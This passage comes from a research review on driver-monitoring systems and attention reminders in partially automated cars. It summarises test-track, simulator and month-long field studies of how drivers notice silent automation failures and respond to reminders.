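Cameras have more trouble when part of the face is covered. FIA's *ADAC Investigates Sensors That Could Prevent Crashes Caused by Fatigue or Distraction* (2022) reports that ADAC tested prototypes from four companies and found weaknesses only when something covered certain parts of the face. According to people in the industry interviewed for TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review*, systems have since become better at coping with difficult light, sunglasses, facial hair and masks, but making them work for everyone is still hard. The technology was more limited at the time of the AttenD field test, in which the researchers excluded people with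 glasses, beards or heavy mascara.

Euro NCAP now requires systems to handle most of this before they can score points:

| Condition | What the 2026 protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | Must work |
| Glasses that let through more than 70% of the light | Must work |
| Sunglasses that let through less than 15% | Must work or tell the driver that it isn't working |
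| Face mask | Must work |
| Beard longer than 150 mm | Must work |
| Hat, or a fringe over the eyes | Must work or tell the driver that it isn't working |

The percentages refer to the infrared light the camera uses, so sunglasses that look dark to a person may be nearly transparent to the system. These are requirements, not measured results. Car makers supply the evidence, and laboratories check a sample of it with the test driver wearing a randomly chosen accessory. The laboratories also drive each car on public roads and record needless warnings, which could eventually provide better false-alarm figures than a magazine can.

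What Car? found that the driver of a Lexus LBX got repeated warnings until he raised his seat, because the camera on the steering column could not see his eyes.

### Drivers who look but miss the hazard

Even a perfect gaze tracker would leave some missed hazards unexplained. Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, showed 20 licensed drivers 320 short dashcam videos and asked them to report where the hazards were. When participants also had to monitor something off to the side, they missed more hazards, including hazards they had looked at, which made up about a third of the misses in this condition.

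A warning that only gets drivers to look at the hazard could therefore prevent at most two-thirds of these misses. In a small follow-up with eight drivers, Wee and colleagues gave a visual alert after either 1 or 1.5 seconds of looking away. The 1.5-second limit rarely triggered an alert. They suggest that frequent alerts at 1 second may reduce both kinds of miss, perhaps because drivers who look back sooner have more time to understand the scene. However, eight drivers are too few to rely on.

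Researchers also lack a firm standard for judging these systems, because nobody can observe attention directly. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* compared four budget algorithms with a baseline drawn from video of 24 drivers. People watching video can't be sure what a driver noticed, so an algorithm that agrees with them can still be wrong. The best of the four algorithms used the car's speed as well as where the driver was looking. Safe-D, an American university research programme, likewise concludes that glance location alone isn't enough to tell whether a driver is attentive.

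### Detecting thought

Drivers who are lost in thought tend to stare straight ahead, so a timer that runs only when they look away scores them as fully attentive. Kircher and colleagues describe an older approach that measures the percentage of gaze that falls near the centre of the road. Less than 58 percent over a minute indicates visual distraction, and more than 92 percent indicates that the driver's mind is elsewhere.

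The upper limit is hard to set. In one study, drivers on real roads looked at the road centre about 70 to 80 percent of the time, but in a simulator study the figure for normal driving was more than 90 percent. A quiet, straight road might also raise the figure, and the system would then wrongly classify an attentive driver as daydreaming.

Newer methods combine several signals. In *Driver Visual-Cognitive Distraction Monitoring*, Uccello et al. (2026) propose an index that combines eye tracking with vehicle measurements. It is meant to detect a mixture of visual and mental distraction that they regard as a precursor to full mental distraction. Vehicle data makes sense when the driver is steering, but it should help less under partial automation, because the car's movements then mostly reflect what the automation is doing.

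### Predicting readiness to take over

A system could try to predict how fast a driver would respond instead of inferring what she is thinking. Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, attempted this with data from 34 drivers in a motion simulator. The drivers supervised partial automation while a grey screen intermittently hid the road for three seconds at a time, while they repeated numbers from memory, or under both conditions. A tone then signalled them to take over, and in the critical events a collision was three or four seconds away.

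A machine-learning model used each driver's characteristics and their gaze in the five seconds before the tone to predict how long the driver would take to brake or steer. The analysis covered 105 takeovers by 33 of the drivers, and the predictions were off by 0.275 seconds on average.

The model's root-mean-square error of 0.34 seconds is small partly because the reaction times didn't vary much. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the model explained either 44 or 35 percent of the variance, depending on the measure. Together, these figures imply that always guessing the average reaction time would have given an error of roughly 0.43 to 0.46 seconds.

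The most influential predictor was whether the driver had advanced training, which 12 participants had from jobs such as police or ambulance driving. Driving experience and age also mattered. The most useful camera measurements were a feature of blinking that indicates fatigue and the time spent looking at the road. Gonçalves and colleagues dropped the AttenD budget from the final model because it didn't improve the predictions. This may not show how useful AttenD is in normal use, since the algorithm counted the grey screen as looking away, and the experimenters controlled when the screen appeared.

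The importance of drivers' characteristics should also be treated with caution. With 33 people and about three takeovers each, a combination of age, experience and training could nearly identify an individual. If takeovers by the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, the model could have learned how fast that person usually reacts, which wouldn't help it predict a new driver's reaction. Gonçalves and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not aim for a model that generalises. Seeing Machines funded the work and supplied the camera, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

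Finally, every takeover began with a tone, so the model doesn't predict how quickly a driver would notice a silent failure.

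## Test-track and simulator trials of attention reminders

To test whether attention reminders help drivers detect silent failures, researchers have to stage a failure without any warning, which they can do safely on a closed track or in a simulator. In the best-known trials, on a test track in Sweden, drivers who received reminders watched the road closely, but more than a quarter of them still hit an obstacle.

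### Volvo's three experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. The researchers and drivers all worked for Volvo Cars, but none of the drivers worked on driving automation. Each driver supervised a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Special software steered the XC90 and kept its distance almost perfectly.

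After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. The driver behind then had about three seconds before reaching the object. An attentive driver could have seen it earlier, because it was briefly visible from a bend more than ten seconds away before the lead car hid it again.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Crashes |
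|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short and general | None | Dummy car | None possible, as the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes on road | Dummy car | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Dummy car | 5 |

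In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told that their self-driving car could manage the whole drive, but that they should supervise it with their hands off the wheel. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one of them stared at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. Another driver was asleep when an object appeared ahead. The car braked by itself and stopped just short of it.

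In the other two experiments, the car neither braked for the object nor gave a warning. The manual in the second experiment explained that the car's sensors had limits and that the driver was responsible for safety. A reminder icon appeared on the instrument panel if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or mostly looked away for 12 seconds. If the driver ignored it, the icon turned red and the car slowed gently.

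Drivers in the third experiment took a class between one day and two weeks before the drive, except for six who took it the same day. In the class, drivers were told that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Half of all the drivers also received a reminder if they let go of the wheel for more than five seconds.

Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the car's path 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for drivers in the first experiment. Over the whole drive, the two groups differed mostly in how long each look away lasted. Drivers with reminders never looked away for more than 8 seconds, but they looked away more often (664 times an hour compared with 566), so their total time with eyes on the path was only slightly higher, at 82 percent compared with 79 percent.

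Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments hit the object. The class made little visible difference. Of the drivers who took it, 27 percent crashed, compared with 31 percent of those who only read the manual.

Drivers in the second experiment had experienced another failure halfway through, when the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 did nothing, and the car steered back after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues suggest that one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that trust returns within 15 minutes. The first explanation would fit the narrow transfer in the Berlin training experiments. But those six drivers had also seen the car correct its own mistake, which may have given them a reason to leave the next problem to the car too.

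### What drivers did when the object appeared

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings of the same 76 drivers and noted when each one first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel, steered and braked. They call the event a system limitation because the drivers had been told that the car wouldn't detect such objects, but for the driver it was a silent failure.

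All 55 drivers who avoided the object had their hands on the wheel and had started steering at least a second before reaching it. Only six of them also braked. Of the 21 who crashed, about two-thirds put a hand on the wheel, about half steered and none braked.

The claim that drivers crashed while looking at the object is based on the finding that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. But those who crashed had looked away more often shortly before that. In the third experiment, 38 percent of them looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the object. A few drivers may therefore have crashed partly because they looked back too late.

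Ten of the 21 also said they had not noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although recordings show they were looking at the road when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues argue that drivers were attending but wrongly predicted what the car would do. That fits a driver who was about to steer around the bag but held back, expecting the car to do it. It doesn't explain as well why drivers failed to notice the object, which looks more like inattention. Drivers who avoided the object may also have noticed it late, so these accounts don't show how much late noticing mattered.

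#### Trust

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 30 with medium or low trust. Drivers with high and low trust looked surprised at about the same time, more than seven seconds before reaching the object. But those with high trust steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. The drivers with high trust apparently noticed something unusual and then waited for the car to act.

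However, drivers gave these ratings when they already knew what had happened. Someone who has just swerved around a bag may conclude that she didn't trust the car much. The timing data are harder to explain this way, but drivers who waited could also have reported high trust partly because they had waited.

Pipkorn and colleagues describe a cruise-control experiment that provides better evidence. Drivers whose adaptive cruise control silently failed braked later for a slowing car than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. Both groups had handed over the accelerator, but only the first had reason to expect their car to brake. This result is what one would expect from the predictive-processing account.

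#### Hands on the wheel

In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who were not. Drivers with the requirement also steered no earlier than those without it. Seven of the nine who crashed under the requirement had their hands on the wheel beforehand, so most were physically ready to steer but didn't do so in time.

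The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of requiring drivers to hold the wheel runs from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to about 29 points more. Holding the wheel did seem to help in the Delft experiment with the fallen tree, where drivers were distracted most of the time. It may help most when drivers aren't watching the road, perhaps because it leaves them less to do once they look up.

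#### The type of object

Drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier with the dummy car than with the bag, probably because the car was larger, but they did not steer significantly earlier. In the third experiment, eight drivers hit the car and eight hit the bag. The published counts imply that seven of those who hit the car had started to steer, compared with three of those who hit the bag.

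Some drivers may have thought they could safely drive over the bag. Two of the five who hit it in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some thought a collision in a controlled test probably wouldn't be dangerous. Hitting the bag therefore doesn't always mean that the driver failed to detect it, though drivers hit the dummy car about as often.

### Predicting who would crash

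Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, used recordings of 54 of the drivers to look for warning signs during the half-hour before the object appeared. They found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing:

- The driver looked at the road ahead too little.
- The driver's gaze was unusually concentrated on the centre of the road.
- The driver was slow to respond to attention reminders.

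An algorithm that combined all three was very good at distinguishing drivers who crashed from those who didn't. Tivesten and colleagues say a car with an eye tracker could run the algorithm during a drive and respond to a disengaged driver by reducing what the automation does or switching it off.

The first two patterns can occur in different drivers, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A simple limit on looking away would detect only the first. The third pattern suggests that reminders could also be used to measure engagement, because a driver's response time may show how engaged she is even if the reminder does little to help her.

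Pipkorn and colleagues report that low attention to the road was the most common of the three patterns and was present in 70 percent of the drivers who crashed. The reminders in the Volvo trials made drivers look at the road more on average, but many of those who later crashed still looked at it too little. A stricter system might have prevented some of those crashes.

The algorithm needs testing on other drivers. With three behavioural measures and only 54 drivers, it is easy to find a rule that separates these drivers but works less well on new ones. All 54 also met the same event on the same track, so the patterns might not predict who would miss a pedestrian or a faded lane marking.

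### Limits of the Volvo trials

All 76 drivers who could have crashed received reminders. The 30 drivers in the first experiment received none, but their car braked for the object. The trials therefore show that keeping your eyes on the road isn't enough to avoid a crash. Reminders may still help, since nobody knows how many drivers would have crashed without them.

The first experiment gives little indication of whether its drivers would have acted without the automatic braking. Only one of the 30 steered before the braking began, but the car started braking two seconds before it would have hit the object. In the third experiment, the median driver steered between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds before reaching the object, so most drivers in the first experiment would probably not have acted yet even if they were going to.

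A proper test would randomly assign drivers to travel with or without reminders and let the car drive on towards the object. If reminders reduced crashes from 45 to 28 percent, a large benefit, researchers would need about 125 drivers in each group for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Random assignment would also give a fairer estimate of the effect on gaze, because drivers with reminders in the Volvo trials had also received more detailed instructions that put more emphasis on their duty to supervise.

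The study also had no group that drove by hand. Some attentive drivers in ordinary cars would presumably hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead, so automation may not have caused all 21 crashes.

Other features of the trials make the 28 percent figure a poor guide to real roads. The drivers worked for Volvo and might have trusted its car more than other people would. Two test leaders sat in the car, the only other traffic was the lead car, and the dummy did not look very realistic. The automation was also nearly flawless for half an hour. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a car that sometimes wandered in its lane would give drivers more reason to stay ready.

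The trials may have made reminders look more effective than they are, because a person watching a video of the driver's face decided when to give them, rather than a camera system that had to recognise where the driver was looking. The researchers' employer has a commercial interest in how cars divide work with drivers, so independent replication would be valuable, although the results are hardly favourable to supervised automation.

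### Drivers with and without prompts

An earlier trial did include a group without reminders. Vasquez (2015), in *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers’ Trust, Satisfaction*, analysed data from a test-track study for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The 56 drivers supervised a prototype car for three one-hour sessions while the experimenters gave them email, navigation and web-browsing tasks on a tablet. One group got a prompt after two consecutive seconds of inattention, another after seven, and a third got none. A prompt began as a yellow visual alert. If the driver didn't respond, it turned red and the system added a vibration, then a sound that lasted until the driver took the wheel.

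In one session, the experimenter made the car drift out of its lane in about three seconds, without an alert. The system also stopped giving attention prompts during the drift, so drivers had to notice it themselves.

| During the silent drift | Prompts after 2 seconds | Prompts after 7 seconds | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up | 44% | 80% | 41% |
| Took the wheel | 44% | 70% | 35% |
| Left the lane | 88% | 85% | 100% |

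The seven-second prompts got more drivers to look up, and this was the only statistically significant effect. Vasquez describes these drivers as over five times more likely to look up than drivers without prompts, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share who looked up was only about twice as high. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 24.6. The table's figure of 44 percent looking up in the two-second group may be wrong, because the thesis's statistical model fits 56 percent instead.

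Surprisingly, prompting drivers sooner seems to have worked less well. Drivers in the two-second group received 223 prompts an hour, compared with 64 in the seven-second group. About 44 percent of all prompts were false, meaning the driver was watching the road or had already looked back. Some drivers learned to ignore the early stages of a prompt, and a few ignored even the last stage to finish their task. Vasquez also suggests that drivers who received frequent prompts may have relied on them to decide when to look. A driver who did so would be especially vulnerable when the prompts stopped.

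Because the prompts were turned off, the trial tested whether reminders leave drivers with a better habit of looking, and it probably underestimates how much a working system would help. With the prompts on, a driver who had just looked down at the tablet when the drift began would have received a two-second prompt before the car left the lane. A seven-second prompt would usually have come too late, so the seven-second group's better result more likely reflects how they had learned to monitor.

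The drivers were also doing visually demanding tasks because the experimenters asked them to. Reminders may have a larger or smaller effect on people who choose when to look at a screen.

### Consequences for ignoring a reminder

Some drivers will ignore a prompt if there are no consequences for doing so. In *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested designs with consequences for drivers who failed to respond. Their 25 licensed drivers used a prototype that mimicked the basic functions of partial automation. The earlier work for NHTSA had used incomplete versions of the designs, and Llaneras and colleagues wanted to test versions closer to what a manufacturer might sell.

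The consequences made drivers substantially more likely to comply with the system's prompts and alerts. But a driver who responds to alerts may still miss a failure that happens between them.

Llaneras and colleagues also exposed drivers to unexpected lane drifts. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers handled a silent drift more successfully when ignoring visual reminders led to a requirement to hold the wheel. This is more encouraging than the Volvo result on holding the wheel, perhaps because the type of failure was different. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn as the car begins to drift, and needs to make only a small correction. When a lead car swerves to reveal an obstacle, the driver feels nothing unusual in the wheel and has to realise that the car won't avoid the obstacle.

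With 25 drivers, the trial gives only a rough estimate of any benefit. It also doesn't separate the effect of holding the wheel from the effect of facing a consequence, because the consequence was having to hold the wheel.

### Silent failures with and without a visual task

Researchers can also test whether looking matters by making drivers look away and measuring how much worse they do. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, did this in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. Two of the researchers worked for Seeing Machines, whose monitoring system recorded gaze. Thirty drivers supervised automation at 70 mph on a simulated motorway while reading aloud words that appeared on roadside signs. In one of two drives, they also had to find and touch upward-pointing arrows on a screen in the centre console.

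The automation silently switched off six times in each drive. The steering angle changed by a barely noticeable 0.2 degrees, and a small display showed that the automation was off. Drivers knew that failures would happen, but not when.

In the ten seconds before a failure, about 75 percent of drivers' fixations were on the road area when they only had to read the signs, compared with 34 percent when they also had the arrows task. They took over after an average of 1.5 seconds without the arrows task and 2.2 seconds with it. The car's centre crossed into another lane after 15 failures without the task and 35 with it. The researchers had every driver do both drives and balanced the order, so differences between careful and careless people can't explain these results.

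This is fairly good evidence that looking at the road more helps drivers respond to a silent failure, if they expect failures and know what to do. The arrows also occupied drivers' minds and hands, so looking away from the road may not explain all of the extra delay.

Drivers took over after all 360 failures, which looks much better than Volvo's result. But they met a failure every one to three minutes and got faster with practice, from 2.2 seconds at the first failure in a drive to 1.6 at the third. Real failures are too rare to give drivers that practice. The failures also became more obvious over time, since a car that nobody is steering eventually leaves its lane. A driver who misses the first cue gets a stronger one, whereas a driver who expects the car to avoid an obstacle can keep waiting until there is no room left.

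Response time alone can mislead. Drivers responded faster to failures on bends than on straight sections (1.5 seconds compared with 2.4), but 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, because an unsteered car leaves its lane sooner there.

### Silent failures with different displays

In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues tested displays that might help drivers notice what the automation has missed. They did not test reminders. Each of the 48 drivers used one version of a head-up display in a simulator, either by day or at night. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the automation had detected, another saw a green line along its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

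Each driver met six hazards that the automation failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. Three of the hazards were visible from the start, and three were hidden at first. No warning sounded. A driver with the boxes could notice that the hazard didn't have one, and a driver with the planned path could see that it ran straight through the hazard.

Drivers did not take over in about 15 percent of the events that Wang and colleagues counted. The display had no significant overall effect on whether they took over. They were more likely to take over by day than at night, and when the hazard had been visible from the start. Drivers who reported being more aware of the situation also took over more often.

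Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help by improving awareness. The boxes did raise drivers' ratings of their own awareness compared with no display. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted in time, so the ratings may partly reflect the outcome. The experiment had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so the null result is weak evidence. The paper's counts also cover only 218 events, although 48 drivers with six events each would produce 288.

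More worryingly, drivers who saw the planned path, with or without the boxes, trusted the automation more than those without a display, even though it had repeatedly planned paths into hazards. If this trust carried over to real driving, it could delay responses, as high trust seems to have done at Volvo's track.

### Late responses and absent ones

The trials measure different things, and most of them vary something other than reminders, so their results can't be combined into one estimate:

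| Trial and comparison | Gaze | Response | Collisions or lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues: reminders and fuller instructions, or neither | Eyes on path before the event 93%, or 76% | No fair comparison, as the car braked for those without reminders | 21 of 76 with reminders crashed, no fair comparison without |
| Pipkorn and colleagues: hands-on-wheel rule, or no rule | Eyes on road in the last seconds for nearly everyone | Median steering 1.3 s before the object, or 1.6 s | 9 of 30 crashed, or 7 of 30 |
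| Vasquez: prompts after 7 seconds, or none | 80% looked up during the drift, or 41% | 70% took the wheel, or 35% | 85% left the lane, or 100% |
| Llaneras and colleagues: consequences for ignoring alerts | More compliance with prompts to attend | More successful interventions in a lane drift | – |
| Louw and colleagues: no visual task, or a visual task | 75% of fixations on the road, or 34% | Takeover after 1.5 s, or 2.2 s | 15 lane departures, or 35 |
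| Wang and colleagues: different head-up displays | Not among the measures | No clear effect of the display | No takeover in 32 of 218 events, no significant effect of the display |

Of the 21 drivers who crashed at Volvo's track, 11 steered too late and ten did not steer at all. Interviews suggest that many of the ten eventually understood the problem. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. A driver who would have steered half a second after the collision counts as not having responded, so the difference between the two groups is partly just how long the drivers waited.

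Late responses may come from how drivers judge an approaching object. Safe-D (2021) ran a simulator experiment on silent failures and also analysed crashes and near-crashes from everyday driving. Models based on looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, predicted drivers' responses better than models based on a typical reaction time. Looming increases slowly at first and then very quickly. If a driver is closing at 70 km/h on a car 60 metres ahead, the distance halves in about 1.5 seconds, and the car's image is then growing four times as fast. A driver who expects the automation to brake, and reacts only when that growth becomes alarming, may therefore have too little time left to steer.

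In the simulator with head-up displays, a driver counted as successful if she turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough before the collision. The simulation then paused, so nobody knows whether she would have avoided the hazard. The average lead time was only 1.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres, so some of the successful drivers might have crashed on a real road.

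The American lane-drift trial is the clearest example of reminders changing how drivers respond without changing the outcome much. The reported percentages are consistent with 17 drivers receiving no prompts and 20 receiving seven-second prompts. Without prompts, 11 drivers never took the wheel, and the other six took it but still left the lane. With seven-second prompts, only six never took it, but at least 11 of the 14 who did still left the lane. The prompts seem to have led some drivers to respond late instead of not at all. This made little difference on an empty track, but in traffic a driver who regains control just after leaving the lane has a better chance of avoiding a collision than one who never responds.

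## Observation and surveys of drivers who live with attention reminders

Studies of everyday driving can show how drivers treat attention reminders once the novelty has worn off. Owners use their cars for months, mostly unobserved, and have time to learn exactly what a reminder requires of them, whereas drivers in a test-track trial use an unfamiliar car for a few hours at most, usually with a researcher on board. Studies of everyday driving provide little direct evidence on failure detection, because researchers can't safely stage dangerous silent failures in ordinary traffic.

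### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

The most detailed record comes from *Finding windows of opportunity*, by Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed video of 14 drivers who each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. After 90 minutes of training, the drivers used the car as their own, together driving 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, switched on.

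These cars inferred attention from steering torque. They had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. The reminders had four stages:

1. A grey icon of hands on a wheel and a written instruction appeared on the central screen. A blue light flashed, but there was no sound.
2. The icon turned red, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded.
3. Two tones sounded.
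4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive.

The first stage could last about 15 seconds, although the car sometimes shortened or skipped stages. Drivers received 3,858 reminders, or roughly one every three miles, and 98 percent of these ended at the first stage. The weekly figures moved in opposite directions:

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
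|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers. By the fourth week, alerts that ended at the first stage were 26 percent more frequent than in the first week (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 38 percent). Escalated alerts were 64 percent less frequent (interval 23 to 83 percent), but there were only 72 of them in total.

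### Learning when to respond

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the reminders and took more frequent but shorter breaks from supervising. Drivers had a reason to learn the timing, because regular users of partial automation find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike lockouts, according to an earlier survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving*.

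The alerts became more frequent, even though a driver who had learned the timer perfectly could have avoided them all by nudging the wheel just before each one. Drivers seem to have treated the silent first stage as a signal to nudge the wheel, knowing that nothing worse would happen for several seconds. Vasquez suspected something similar in the American lane-drift trial, where drivers may have relied on frequent prompts to decide when to look.

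The position of drivers' hands supports this. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of the alert sequences in the first week and 43 percent by the fourth. Applied to the rates above, those percentages imply that alerts with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140. These estimates are rough, since the video did not show the hands in nearly a fifth of cases, but they suggest that the 26 percent rise understates how much drivers changed. Many of the early alerts went to people who were holding the wheel, as Tesla required, but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

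The evidence that drivers responded faster is mixed. The average first-stage alert became about 0.4 seconds shorter, with almost all of the decrease coming after the first week. Yet drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last. By week four, they also let go again about 1.1 seconds sooner after the alert stopped. Drivers ended some alerts without steering by hand, turning a dial on the wheel in 14 percent of cases and nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body in 3 percent.

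The researchers also did not time the breaks. They coded what drivers did during each alert and for ten seconds before and after it, so the data do not include the length of breaks that began earlier or any record of breaks that ended before an alert. The conclusion that breaks became shorter is an inference, mainly from the fall in escalated alerts. The inference is reasonable because a driver who ignores the car for half a minute will normally trigger an escalation.

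Lockouts provide weaker evidence of learning than the table suggests. Only four drivers were locked out, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the weekly decline mostly reflects that driver. That driver tried to switch Autopilot back on in three of the 12 trips, once within two seconds. Two others also tried, perhaps because they had not understood that Autopilot was unavailable for the rest of the drive. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first alert appeared. Some of these drivers may have thought that touching the wheel was enough, while others may have been too absorbed or drowsy to notice the alert.

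### Reminders that draw the eyes to the screen

Before a first-stage alert, drivers spent 77 percent of the time looking at the road or mirrors. That share fell to 56 percent during the alert and rose to 74 percent afterwards. Nearly all of the lost time went to the central screen, which took 12 percent of looking time before the alert and 32 percent during it. Looks at other places away from the road, such as a phone in the driver's lap, stayed at 11 or 12 percent. On average, then, the reminder mostly moved drivers' eyes from the road to the message to hold the wheel, and did not get them to look up from something else.

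A drop of 21 percentage points over a three-second alert adds only about 0.6 seconds of looking away, or three and a half minutes per 1,000 miles at the week-four rate. But the timing is especially bad if a silent failure is developing, because a driver who has not been supervising then spends part of her first attentive moment looking at the screen.

The finding that drivers looked away from the road more as the month went on needs qualifying, because the share of time they spent looking at the road around first-stage alerts can't have changed much. In those moments, looks at places such as the driver's lap took up 9 percentage points more of the time in week four than in week one, but looks at the screen took up 8 points less. Drivers also spent 9 points more of the time on activities unrelated to driving. They seem to have swapped looks at the car's display for looks at their phones and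 belongings, which is probably worse, since the display shows the speed and what Autopilot is doing.

Darkness and sunglasses often hid drivers' eyes. Gaze data are missing for about a third of the first-stage alerts, 42 of the 72 escalated ones and 11 of the 16 lockouts. The gaze results therefore mostly describe routine alerts in daylight and show very little about where drivers were looking when they ignored alerts for longest.

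In cars that monitor drivers with a camera, alerts also draw drivers' eyes away from the road. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied 14 people who each spent a month driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The system asked them to take back the steering 265 times. In the five seconds before a request, 83 percent of drivers' glances were at the road and 8 percent were at the instrument panel. In the five seconds after it, 68 percent were at the road and 27 percent were at the panel. Drivers' longer looks at the road also shortened, with the 85th percentile falling from 6.6 to 1.8 seconds, as they glanced back and forth to find out what had happened.

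These were requests to take over, not attention reminders, so the comparison with the Teslas is loose. Looks at the centre screen or down at the lap fell from 5 to 2 percent, so the requests did interrupt other activities. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, and those already touching it took 1.8 seconds. The extra 0.6 seconds did little harm here because Super Cruise keeps the car in its lane until the driver steers, but after a silent failure nothing would be steering during that time.

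### Four weeks with a Volvo

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, looked at what drivers do with their eyes and hands between reminders. They lent one of two Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars' partial automation, Pilot Assist, also used a torque sensor. From video of highway driving, the researchers coded how much of the time drivers spent on activities that needed both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, which split the drivers into three groups:

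| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before the updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B: after the steering improved | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C: after reminders also became stronger | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out more careful with the automation than without it, and finished less careful. This change, which looks like growing complacency, is based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist on the highway for a total of one hour, and those in group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's figure of 24.7 percent therefore represents about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming and doing similar tasks, so a few long meals could account for it. The rise was statistically significant in group B but not in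 group A.

Group C is more informative, because its nine drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours. From the start, they spent about a third of that time on other activities. They also had the strongest reminders, with an icon that turned red and tones that became more urgent. But Reagan and colleagues had changed their recruitment to find people who drove a lot on highways, and this group's training put more emphasis on the benefits of the automation, so the comparison can't show that stronger reminders backfired. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that heavy use on roads where the system works well may speed up the change in behavior, as SEEV would also predict.

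Drivers in all three groups kept at least one hand on the wheel nearly all of the time, even with Pilot Assist on. The largest share of hands-off driving was 6.2 percent, in group A's second fortnight. A driver can hold the wheel with one hand while eating with the other, so drivers can largely comply with a hands-on rule and still often be distracted.

Over the whole month, only group C did more of these activities with Pilot Assist than without it, although IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did. When the figures above are weighted by hours driven, groups A and B spent about 11 percent of their time on such activities with Pilot Assist, and 14 and 12 percent when driving by hand. IIHS also describes an earlier study with similar results. If that study is *Disengagement from driving when using automation during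 a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), it is not independent support, because it analysed an earlier version of group A's data.

### Hands-free cars with camera monitoring

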